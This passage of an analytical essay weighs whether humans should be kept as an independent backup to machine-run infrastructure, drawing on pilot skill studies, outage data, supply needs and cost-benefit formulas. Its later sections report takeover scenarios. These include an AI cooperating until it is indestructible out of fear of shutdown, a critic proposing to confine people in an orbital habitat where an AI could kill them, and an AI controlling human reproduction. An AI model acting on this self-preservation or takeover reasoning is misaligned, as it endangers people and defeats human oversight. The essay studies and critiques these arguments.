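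In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute unaided, while those who had not asked solved 3.86, though weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask. *AI Cosmos* (2026) compared three kinds of AI help for 54 people learning algorithms. Those whose AI came with a workbench for writing, running and correcting their own code learned most, but the study had no group without AI.

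*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that experiments like Shen and Tamkin's do not by themselves establish a lasting loss of skill. One of the longer delays before a test in the trials Fan describes was 45 days, while people serving as a backup might need their skills after 20 years. In that 45-day trial, people who had used a chatbot freely scored 11 percentage points lower than people who had studied in the traditional way.

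Airline pilots are probably the closest existing thing to a human reserve, since they spend much of each flight supervising an autopilot and take over if it fails. EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), a bulletin from Europe's aviation safety regulator, warns that constant use of automation does not maintain pilots' manual flying skills. Some European airlines require full automation except at take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to switch it off whenever possible. EASA recommends more manual practice but does not require it.

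Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports a talk by Sunjoo Advani, whose company had surveyed just over twenty airlines. About 30% of the airlines admitted knowing little about how well their pilots could fly manually. In separate data from one airline, 25 to 30% of pilots used a lot of rudder after disconnecting the autopilot on approach, though their landings were not necessarily bad. Advani also described a senior examiner who had trouble flying straight and level with the automation off.

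Pilots practise manual flying too little because many airlines discourage or forbid it with passengers aboard, and because pilots fear that the flight-data monitoring system will flag their deviations. The least experienced pilots practise least. None of this evidence compares today's pilots with earlier ones, so it can't show how much skill pilots have lost.

*Cognitive Skill Degradation* tested the effects of time away from the job more directly, with 24 airline pilots in a simulator. Eight were current, eight had last flown 6 to 12 months earlier, and eight had last flown 12 to 24 months earlier. Knowledge of how the automated systems work and interact seemed to fade most. The ability to gather and combine information also declined more than planning or communication, and the pilots who had been away longest were slightly slower at it. The groups were tiny, but the modest decline suggests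 that human reserves might need a refresher only every year or so. However, these pilots had flown for a living, and reserves who had never run the real system would start from a much lower level of skill.

### Failures that people cause

People kept as a backup can cause failures before anyone needs their help. For *Annual outage analysis 2026*, Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk of the Uptime Institute, which studies data-centre reliability, asked operators how far human error had contributed to their significant outages over the previous three years. Of the 220 who answered, 31% called it a major contributor, 30% a moderate one and 31% a minor one, while 8% said it had played no part. In a related question, 59% of respondents named staff failing to follow procedures, the most common problem.

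The previous year's survey gave a lower figure for a narrower question. Nearly 40% of organisations had suffered a major outage caused by human error within three years, according to McMorrow Reports' *Uptime's 7th annual data center outage analysis shows improvement but new risks*. The figure depends heavily on what people count as a cause. If a technician installs a faulty update, the cause could be the software, the decision to install it or the tests that missed the problem. Donnellan and colleagues therefore usually treat human error as a contributing factor rather than a root cause.

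A survey of outages also leaves out those that staff prevented. Suppose a site's staff cause nine outages a year and prevent twenty, and one more happens in spite of them. Human error would account for 90% of the outages, but without the staff there would be 21 a year instead of 10.

In 2018 Microsoft sank a sealed steel container of servers off the Orkney Islands and left it running for 25 months with no staff on hand. DCD's *Microsoft confirms Project Natick underwater data center is no more* reports that 6 of the 855 underwater servers failed (0.7%), compared with 8 of 135 (5.9%) in an ordinary data centre on land. This fits Microsoft's statement that the underwater rate was one-eighth of the rate on land. TechRadar's *Microsoft's deep sea experiment just revealed some very shocking server data* gives eight underwater failures, which would make the underwater rate about one-sixth of the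 rate on land.

Chance is an unlikely explanation. If the servers had been equally reliable in both places, the 135 on land would have had 8 or more of the 14 failures less than once in 5,000 trials. But the container differed from the data centre in several ways. It held dry nitrogen, which corrodes parts less than oxygen does, its surroundings stayed at a steady temperature, and nobody was there to bump into anything. Microsoft's team thought the nitrogen and the absence of people were the main reasons, but said it had not yet confirmed this. A locked server room full of ordinary air would have been a useful comparison.

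Nobody repaired the failed servers. Microsoft expected to replace all the servers in such a data centre about every five years, so the design still depends on factories even though it needs no technicians on site.

The experiment gives planners some reason to keep people away from working machines, but Bainbridge's argument is a reason to let people practise on them. Separate equipment would help with both concerns. For example, a reserve of people could run its own small power station, where its mistakes would harm nobody else.

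### When the machines also supply the water

Even perfectly trained people would fail as a backup if the setback also cut off their food and water. People survive only a few days without water. City water systems generally need electricity for pumping and treatment, and shops need frequent deliveries. In a machine-run world, machines would probably grow the food as well, and people would ask them for medical advice and instructions.

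Vinge was right that human minds work without massive connectivity, but people still need supplies. If machines provide those supplies, a machine failure is a common-cause failure that a few days later stops the people as well.

People can serve as a backup only while their food and water last, so it matters how long the repair takes. In 2025 the European Commission urged households to keep enough supplies for 72 hours, several times as long as the Iberian blackout lasted. If restarting a machine-run region took 30 days and the crew had food and water for ten, they would finish about a third of the work before they had to leave to find more.

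A crew repairing a substation would need supplies for their families too, since few people would keep working while their children went hungry. If each worker had three dependants, a stock that could supply the crew alone for 40 days would last ten. Sending half the workers and their families away would stretch it to 20 days, but if half the crew works at half the speed, a 30-day repair would take 60.

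People are an independent backup only if they can live without the machines for longer than it takes to restart or rebuild them. Stored supplies might be enough for a restart. Rebuilding could take generations, so people would already have to be growing their own food when the machines failed, because a new farm produces nothing until its first harvest.

### What independence would take

The main drawback of practice is the time it takes. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them a simulator if that idea seemed laughable. An hour per eight-hour shift would take an eighth of their working time. Practising on a simulator doesn't endanger the plant, but simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so trainees need general strategies as well as fixed procedures. Bainbridge's last irony was that the most successful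 automated systems may need the most spending on training, because they give their operators so little to do.

Drills on real equipment carry their own risk. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986 during a test of whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps after a loss of electricity. Organisations also tend to drop drills when the automation works well. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching midshipmen to navigate by the stars in the late 1990s, when satellite navigation seemed to have made it unnecessary. It resumed the lessons in 2015, partly because of worries about attacks on the satellites.

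People also need controls they can use. After the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid, American senators proposed studying whether simpler manual or analogue devices could protect the most important parts of the American grid, and Congress approved a pilot programme in 2019. In a machine-run world, manual controls would restrict the machines as well. Bainbridge pointed out that a computer whose decisions people check in detail has to make them by methods and at a speed that people can follow, even when better methods exist. Planners could limit this restriction by keeping a few simple power stations and workshops unchanged for decades and letting the machines redesign everything else.

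Printed manuals would be cheap for equipment that stayed the same. The artist Michael Mandiberg calculated in 2015 that all of English Wikipedia would fill about 7,500 printed volumes, which would fit in a modest library. But if the machines redesigned equipment every few months, its manuals would go out of date before anyone had learned them.

Stored food is cheap too. An adult who ate only wheat would need about 225 kilograms a year to get 2,100 calories a day. At $250 a tonne, a year's supply for a million people would cost about $56 million, not counting storage or the other foods in a tolerable diet. Finland has kept emergency grain stocks equal to at least six months of normal consumption, and Switzerland requires companies to hold several months' supply of basic foods. These stocks could support a long restart, provided people could also get clean water and cook without the grid.

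Living without the machines permanently is much harder, though some people come close. The Amish, a Christian group with roughly 400,000 members in the United States and Canada, mostly avoid the public electricity grid, and many still farm with horses. They have lived this way for generations, and their numbers double about every twenty years. But they do it for religious reasons, not to serve as a backup. Their formal schooling usually ends at about 14, and they buy steel and medicines from the surrounding economy. They would survive a collapse far better than most people, but few of them could restart a power station, and the engineers who could mostly depend on supermarkets for food.

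No existing institution seems to train people to run heavy industry by hand while living on their own food and power. Armies and submarine crews come closest, but they depend on outside supplies after a few months.

Skills that nobody uses can disappear within a single career. In the 2000s the United States needed a classified material, code-named Fogbank, to refurbish nuclear warheads, but it had last made any in the 1980s. Government auditors reported in 2009 that the programme had kept few records of the process and that almost all the experts had retired or left. Engineers built a new plant and followed the old method as well as they could, but the product was not right. They eventually found that the original had depended on an impurity that the modern process removed. The earlier workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so even complete records of what they knew would have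 left it out.

Regular production would have kept the skill alive, but someone has to pay for it. A reserve of 10,000 people with 40-year careers needs 250 recruits a year. If serious setbacks came at random about once every 200 years, about 18% of recruits would see one before they retired. The rest would spend their careers preparing for a setback that never came, and each government would be tempted to save the money.

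One of the longest-running examples of this kind of upkeep is at Ise in Japan, where carpenters have rebuilt the wooden shrines about every twenty years since the seventh century, so each generation can learn from the one before. The most recent rebuilding, completed in 2013, cost more than 50 billion yen. The custom has lapsed only in bad times. During the civil wars of the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, the main hall of the inner shrine went more than 120 years without being rebuilt.

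## Whether a human backup adds enough to be worth keeping

A reserve of trained people would cost money every year and might wait centuries for an emergency. The case for paying for it depends on how often the machines would fail to recover by themselves and how often people would then succeed. Multiplying a few probabilities shows how these factors combine, though nobody knows the real numbers.

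### The size of the gain

Let d be the chance of a serious setback in a given century, m the chance that automated recovery then fails, and h the chance that people survive and rebuild after the machines have failed. A human backup rescues the future with probability d × m × h. It is worth keeping if

d × m × h > c + r,

where c is the cost of the backup and r is the risk that the people themselves add, for instance by starting a war or building a hostile AI. Both sides are shares of the future's total value.

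Suppose d is 1%, m is 10% and h is 20%. These values are only illustrative, since nobody has measured any of them. The gain is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 2 in 10,000. If better engineering cuts m to 1 in 10,000, the gain falls to 2 in 10 million.

Even the smaller gain can justify a reserve for a planner who cares about the distant future. If the future lasts a million centuries of equal value, using 1% of one century's output for the reserve gives up 1 in 100 million of the total value, a twentieth of that gain. A planner who cares only about the coming century would give up 1% of its value for almost no benefit.

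The far-sighted planner's decision therefore depends mostly on r. With the better machines, a reserve with more than a 2 in 10 million chance of ruining the future each century would do more harm than good. A large, free population is unlikely to be that safe. Toby Ord estimated in *The Precipice* that the total existential risk over the next hundred years was about one in six, nearly all of it from things people do. A reserve living in a few districts with simple machinery could do much less damage than today's governments and laboratories, but nobody knows how much less.

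The formula also assumes that people would rebuild something as valuable as what the setback destroyed. If their new world were half as good, the gain would halve. An AI whose goals the survivors did not share would expect very little gain from keeping them as a backup. The argument is much stronger for a planner who would value any flourishing civilisation.

Here h should be people's chance of success in the setbacks that have already defeated the machines, which may be very different from their chance in a typical setback. Suppose half of all setbacks are software faults, from which the machines fail to recover 20% of the time and people would recover 40% of the time. The other half are pandemics, from which the machines always recover and people never do. On average, the machines still fail 10% of the time and people still succeed 20% of the time, but the true gain is 4 in 10,000, because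 people are needed only after software faults. If the machines failed only in disasters that also killed everyone, the averages could be the same and the gain would be zero.

Better machines can change h as well as m. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) do a similar calculation for catastrophes that AI might cause, multiplying the chance of a catastrophe by the chance that it leads to a permanent loss. They point out that if safeguards mainly prevent the catastrophes people would have recovered from, the chance of recovering from a catastrophe can fall even as the world gets safer.

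The same could happen to a human backup. Suppose half of the machines' unrecovered failures are software faults, of which people could repair 38%, and half are planet-wide physical disasters, of which people could repair 2%. Then h averages 20%, as before. If engineers eliminate nine-tenths of the software failures, m falls only from 10% to 5.5%, but h falls to about 5%. The gain from keeping the backup drops to roughly a seventh of its earlier size.

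Loss of skill would lower h further. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents a model in which human capability collapses suddenly once AI passes a threshold, so people might become much less useful as a backup just as the machines become more reliable.

### Disasters that people would survive and machines would not

A human reserve adds most when a disaster stops the machines but leaves the people alive and able to reach the equipment. *Living with AGI* (funnyfranco, 2025, signed A. Nobody), the essay behind the Effective Altruism Forum's caretaker proposal, suggests severe solar flares, electromagnetic pulses and global system malfunctions as examples. It doesn't estimate how likely these are or how much they would destroy.

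A solar storm can knock out a power grid by disturbing the Earth's magnetic field, which drives currents through long power lines. In March 1989 one shut down Quebec's grid in about 90 seconds and left some six million people without electricity for around nine hours. Small devices pick up little of this current, so most computers and robots would probably survive, and the main job afterwards would be a restart. A nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere does more damage to electronics. In 1962 an American test over the Pacific put out streetlights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away.

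Nuclear strikes on the ground would hit both people and machines, but not everywhere. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* in 2022 that more than five billion people could starve after a war between the United States and Russia, because soot would block the sunlight that crops need. Countries such as Australia would fare much better. The surviving regions might also have working machines, in which case people would not have to rebuild from ruins.

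| Disaster | Does it spare people? | Does it spare machines? | Evidence or source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geomagnetic storm | Yes, until supplies run out | Mostly, but it can stop the grid | Quebec, 1989; A. Nobody |
| Software attack or faulty update | Yes, until supplies run out | No | NotPetya, 2017; CrowdStrike, 2024 |
| Pandemic | No | Yes, if they can run without people | Forethought |
| Nuclear war | In some regions | In some regions | Xia and colleagues; Rodriguez |
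| Large asteroid | Some, if they have enough stored food | Perhaps, with nuclear power or stored energy | Forethought |
| Faulty goals | Only if the machines let them live | Yes | Sienicki and Sienicki |

In a severe pandemic, self-sufficient machines would be the backup for humans, since they could look after the survivors and keep industry running for them. Machines would also cope better than people after a large asteroid strike, and an impact big enough to destroy the machines' shelters would probably destroy people's shelters too.

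The case for a human backup is therefore strongest for a worldwide software failure. The hardware would be intact, people would be unharmed on the first day, and they would not have the flaw that every machine shared. But this is also the danger for which engineers can do most to lower m, with proofs, staged updates and disconnected copies, so it ought to shrink.

Faulty goals are a different sort of failure because nothing visibly breaks. If the machines began to pursue something worthless and their backups held the same goals, automated recovery would work perfectly but restore the fault, so m would be close to 100% for anyone who cared about the outcome. People might be the only ones left who could see the problem, but the machines would still be running and might not let anyone interfere. In this case h depends on whether people have kept the authority and the means to stop the machines,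 and very little on practical skills such as smelting iron.

### Arguments addressed to the machines

Most writers on this subject have tried to persuade other people. Alexey Turchin wrote *Message to Any Future AI* (2021) mainly for an AI that has started improving itself but is not yet superintelligent. He expects such an AI to read whatever people have published about AI, and offers it about forty arguments for sparing humanity. He estimates a chance of around 1% that such a message would make an unsafe AI safer.

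One of Turchin's arguments is that destroying humanity is irreversible, while an AI that spares humanity can still destroy it later. Waiting has option value because the AI might find a use for people that it had not thought of. Turchin admits that this resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an enormous reward should decide what we do. The usual objection to such wagers is that an equally small chance of something terrible could cancel the reward. He replies that the two sides don't balance here, since the AI could make the risk from people as small as it liked.

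That reply is least convincing for the young AI he has in mind, which cannot safely put off the decision because its owners may be about to switch it off. Turchin acknowledges that fear of being switched off would matter far more to it than the value of our atoms. He answers that an attack would provoke resistance, and that the AI would do better to cooperate and trade with people until it had made itself indestructible. This may well be good advice for the AI, but people would be relying on it to remain well disposed once they could no longer stop it.

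Turchin also worked out what keeping people would cost. He put the International Space Station at about 300 tonnes for six people, or 50 tonnes each, though the completed station weighs about 420. He supposes that a superintelligent AI could manage with 10 tonnes, so a habitat for all of humanity would weigh roughly 100 billion tonnes. The Earth weighs about 6 × 10²¹ tonnes, and he takes that to be half of the solid material that is easy to reach in the inner solar system. The habitat would then use

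10¹¹ / (1.2 × 10²²), or about 8 parts in a trillion,

which is less than 1 part in 10¹¹.

Keeping people would also use energy, computing and time, as Turchin notes, and would take a larger share of the resources of an AI that had only the Earth. But even the smaller gain above, 2 in 10 million, is 20,000 times the habitat's share of the available matter. For an AI that had spread through the solar system, the materials needed would be negligible. The risk from people and the value of what they might rebuild would be much more important, and Turchin says less about these. He considers 1% of the value of all the resources an AI could have a safe estimate of people's usefulness, but gives no calculation to support it.

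Keeping humans alive would take few resources, but other ways of keeping the option open would take even fewer. Turchin says that a small group could live in a base of a few thousand tonnes, and that a few milligrams of advanced computing material could hold the information about everyone. If an AI has to kill humanity, he asks it to do so reversibly, by freezing people's brains or scanning them. That might preserve the option of bringing people back, but a frozen brain could not serve as a backup.

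### The open letter and its critics

A 2023 open letter by James Miller, Olle Häggström, Roman Yampolskiy and Alexander Miller asked a future superintelligence to spare humanity for similar reasons. Chakrabarti (2025) revised it and extended the request to the rest of life on Earth. Several of the arguments don't depend on humans being useful after a disaster. One is that the AI may be living in a simulation that tests how it treats people. The letter also says that destroying the biosphere and recreating it later might take more resources than preserving it. A machine determined to destroy it anyway should at least make sure it can restore the Earth to its earlier state.

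Chakrabarti adds that humans may process information differently from machines, in ways that complement them. Among billions of people, a few produce highly unusual ideas, and most of the others maintain the civilisation that makes those few possible. This is one of the rare instrumental arguments for keeping a large population, but it rests on the value of new ideas, and a superintelligence might not need people for those.

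A critic of the 2023 letter, writing from the AI's side, complained that it gave no calculations to show that recreating people would take more resources than keeping them. The critic thought a few thousand people would preserve nearly all the benefits, just as conserving sloths does not require a billion of them. The critic proposed moving them to an orbiting habitat, where the AI could release sedatives or turn off the life support if they caused trouble.

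The critic's reasons for removing everyone else were that people would never accept being ruled, might build a rival AI, and would have an advantage in a long conflict on Earth. Even simple robots need dozens of chemical elements and long supply chains, while people need clean water, shelter and food. These simpler needs are also the best reason anyone gives for keeping people as a backup.

An AI that wanted a working human backup would probably have to tolerate some danger from it. People who can live without the machines are useful when the machines fail, but that independence also makes them hard to control. The orbiting habitat would greatly reduce r, but it would also reduce h to almost nothing, because its occupants would run out of air soon after the life support failed. If confinement cut h from 20% to 0.1%, the first gain of 2 in 10,000 would fall to 1 in a million.

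Another response, also in the AI's voice, accepted the argument from option value only while the AI was unsure what people were useful for. During that time it would keep some of them in some form, because doing so would take few resources. But working out its strategy would be a priority, and once it had done that, option value alone would give it no reason to keep them.

### Caretakers, sealed machines and designed minds

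A. Nobody makes a more specific case for people as caretakers of the machines. Human intelligence is flexible, people heal after injuries, and they could improvise repairs in conditions no automated system had prepared for. The AI would provide all their comfort and security, so they would have strong reasons to keep it running. However, A. Nobody concedes that a superintelligent AI could almost certainly design something better for every one of these jobs, and that people would at most be an extra layer on top of its own systems.

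The arrangement also undermines itself by making the caretakers depend on the machines they are supposed to rescue. They would be eager to repair the AI but might run out of food or water before they finished.

One reader replied to the caretaker proposal that sealed, highly redundant machines would be more robust than a human population, with its unpredictability and politics. That is a reasonable objection to the proposal as it stands, but whether it is right depends on how likely the machines are to fail from a common cause, since a thousand sealed machines with the same flaw would be little better than one. The reader also suggested that if an AI did keep people, it should divide them into separate groups with different amounts of autonomy, so that one rebellion or cultural change could not disable them all.

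Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further in *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that even if a superintelligence would benefit from a variety of perspectives, it could design AI minds that differ from one another far more than people do and use much less energy.

The claim about energy is a forecast. A resting adult uses about 100 watts, roughly a fifth of it in the brain, while a single leading AI chip draws several hundred watts or more. A superintelligence might close that gap, but so far people are the more efficient reserve, at least at rest.

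The claim about variety is plausible for advice. Yudkowsky and Soares support the broader point with cases in which a person and a machine together do worse than the machine alone. Those cases don't apply to a backup, because a person who takes over after the machine fails can't hold it back. Machines that think very differently could also fail together if they used the same chips or power grid. People are useful as a backup mainly because they need food rather than electricity and don't receive software updates.

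A superintelligence could presumably design around this too, with backups that were alive or used some other kind of hardware. But it would have to be confident that it hadn't built the same mistake into all of them. People have an advantage here because the AI did not design them. Programmers working separately still made many of the same errors in Knight and Leveson's experiment, and a single designer seems likely to repeat its errors even more. This is a reason to keep a backup that the AI didn't design, but it doesn't show that the backup has to be human.

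### What else the money could buy

The strongest alternative to a human backup is probably a second machine system that is as different as possible from the main one. For the same price, it is the better purchase if its chance of succeeding after the main system has failed is higher than h, the chance that people would succeed. For example, if people would succeed in one in five of those cases, a second system that succeeded in one in three would be better.

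That standard may not be hard to meet. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, three different programs voting together failed about a third as often as a typical single program. Their task was much easier than restarting an economy, and nothing was damaging the computers, so the result is only weak evidence.

A planner could also pay for both a second system and a human backup. The value of adding people would then depend on which failures they could repair. Suppose, again for illustration, that the main system has a 10 in 10,000 chance each century of failing for good. After such a failure, a second system would succeed 60% of the time and people 20% of the time.

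| Backups in place | Chance of permanent loss per century |
|---|---|
| None | 10 in 10,000 |
| People only | 8 in 10,000 |
| Second machine system only | 4 in 10,000 |
| Both, if people succeed only where the second system would | 4 in 10,000 |
| Both, if their successes are independent | 3.2 in 10,000 |
| Both, if people succeed only where the second system fails | 2 in 10,000 |

A human backup adds nothing in the first of the combined cases, and in the last it adds as much as it would if it were the only backup. The last case probably overstates its value, because people may well not survive a disaster that destroys two very different sets of machines. But if the machines share a hidden software flaw, the human backup could add nearly that much. A planner who already has a good second system should therefore choose and train the human reserve for failures that would disable both machine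 systems.

Storing embryos may be a less expensive way to preserve the species than keeping people alive, and embryos can last a long time. In 2022 an American woman gave birth to twins from embryos stored for thirty years. But embryos have to stay in liquid nitrogen, which evaporates and needs topping up, and somebody must then carry the children and spend many years raising and teaching them.

If machines had to do all of this, they would need artificial wombs. In 2017 researchers in Philadelphia reported keeping premature lambs alive for up to four weeks in fluid-filled bags, but the lambs had already spent most of their development inside their mothers. Even with perfect wombs, the embryos would be useless in the emergency that a human backup is for, because the machines would have stopped. Embryos make more sense as insurance against a pandemic, because machines that were still running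 could bring people back if their goals led them to do so.

A genome stored as data takes up less room and needs no cold storage, but it depends even more on machines, which would have to turn the data into a living cell. Scanned minds have the same weakness.

Records alone are the least expensive option. They increase h by helping survivors who can read and use them, but they are useless without survivors. For a planner with a small budget, supplying good printed manuals to a population that already exists for other reasons is probably a better purchase than any of the alternatives. This is also a reason to doubt that the planner needs a special reserve while billions of people are still alive.

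### How an AI might treat people it kept for use

An AI that accepted the argument for a human backup would want enough people to fill that role, in whatever conditions suited it. Nobody thinks it would keep as few as possible, even though every extra person needs resources and supervision. It would control who had children and raise each generation to find life outside its care unthinkable. People would be safe and even content, because contented caretakers are less likely to rebel. The essay calls this a second Garden of Eden and predicts that the limits on having children would be its weakest point.

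Yudkowsky and Soares expect worse. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution* compares people with chickens. Nobody has found a more efficient way to make eggs than having hens lay them, but factory farms keep hens in terrible conditions because that is the cheapest way to get eggs. Farmers have also bred hens to lay faster, and some modern meat chickens grow breasts so large that they cannot walk.

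Being irreplaceable kept the chickens in existence but did very little else for them. Their conditions improve when someone with power cares about them for their own sake, and wanting cheap eggs gives nobody a reason to do that. Chickens may also stop being useful, since companies are already trying to make meat without animals. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Soares think that an AI that valued some human trait would breed or engineer people with more of it. The people alive today would be unlikely to suit it best.

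The comparison works less well for a backup than for eggs. A hen can lay in a cage, but a person who has never made a decision would be a poor choice to restart a power station. The reader who proposed sealed machines also noted that if the AI made its caretakers completely obedient, they might lose the ability to improvise, which was the reason for keeping them. An AI that wanted people to rebuild industry within decades would have to keep millions of them, with their own farms, workshops and schools.

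This protection is limited, because people can do skilled and inventive work without being free. The Soviet aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev led the work on the Tu-2 bomber while he was a prisoner in a secret police design bureau, and many of his engineers were prisoners too. Their captors needed their judgement, so the engineers got better food than ordinary prisoners and could debate technical questions. An AI that needed human ingenuity could maintain a similar arrangement for generations.

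### People whose usefulness has ended

Most people would never belong to a reserve, so their position depends on what happens when machines can do their jobs. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that humanity could lose control gradually, without any AI trying to seize it. Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) summarises their account. Machines first replace workers and then take over economic decisions, while AI-generated material comes to dominate culture. Governments that depend on machines need their citizens' cooperation less. Each change makes the others easier, and institutions slowly stop serving people.

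Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that governments and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money or can threaten their hold on power, for example by voting. AI that replaces labour removes the financial reason. They compare the result with the resource curse, the tendency of countries that depend on oil or minerals to do worse for their citizens than countries that tax people's work.

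Their own examples show that the curse is not automatic. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly over $8,000 a person each year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under one autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. Norway, whose oil fund is worth over $300,000 for each citizen, did better than either, but it had a stable democracy and an honest civil service before anyone found the oil.

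*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the same comparison to argue that governments should start taxing AI before they lose the incentive to look after people. It says that most citizens of several oil states, including Oman, live in abject poverty. That claim is hard to reconcile with Oman's record on child deaths, but the argument about timing doesn't depend on it. Norway's history suggests that good institutions are much easier to build before the money arrives.

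Political scientists who studied the Gulf states found that rulers often paid for welfare because they feared revolt. *The Intelligence Curse* doubts that the threat of revolt would work against a government with AI surveillance and cheap armed drones. If that is right, voting would be the main protection left. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that proposes giving AI agents a corporate form, relies on that protection. It answers fears of disempowerment by saying that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. This is true of working democracies today, but it doesn't explain why officials who no longer needed workers, taxpayers or soldiers would go on respecting election results.

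*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* offers a stronger reply. If machines do all the work and do not own property, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Even if AIs earned wages, governments could tax them heavily and give the money to people. Owners would still be the customers for any culture the machines produced, and honest AI advisers could warn them if they were losing control. It is therefore more likely that a few people end up with most of the power than that everyone loses it. The post roughly estimates that everyone losing power while AI does what its developers want is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from AI that doesn't do what its developers want.

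The difference may not comfort most people. The richest tenth of American households own roughly nine-tenths of all household-owned shares, so an economy that paid only its shareholders would leave most families with little. Critics also answer that property rights are only as secure as the state that enforces them, and that investors might struggle to own a fair slice of such a fast-changing economy. Still, the reply seems right that someone would remain in charge, at least if AI reliably does what its owners want.

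Jedlička objects to the gradual story on other grounds. It includes feedback that makes matters worse but leaves out feedback that would slow the decline, such as strikes, political movements and open conflict. People also respond to what they expect. Just as a rumour can cause a run on a healthy bank, the belief that machines are about to take over could cause an upheaval before they are able to. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a social singularity. These responses make a slow, unopposed decline less likely, but a violent conflict over AI would itself be a setback and so would raise d.

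Keeping a human backup would do little to slow any of this. Unlike today's grid engineers, people held in reserve for a disaster that has not happened have no work to withhold. Ten thousand of them might secure decent treatment for themselves, but their usefulness would give an AI or a government no practical reason to provide for the other eight billion.

A small amount of concern from AIs might do more for those people than any amount of usefulness. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that training on human writing, or only partly successful work on alignment, could leave AIs caring about us slightly. We would probably save a civilisation of intelligent octopuses from dying out if doing so were safe and took almost no resources. On Turchin's figures, even a billionth of an AI's matter would be enough to provide his habitat for all of humanity a hundred times over. The AI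 could do this without expecting anything in return or giving people any say in how it ran the rest.
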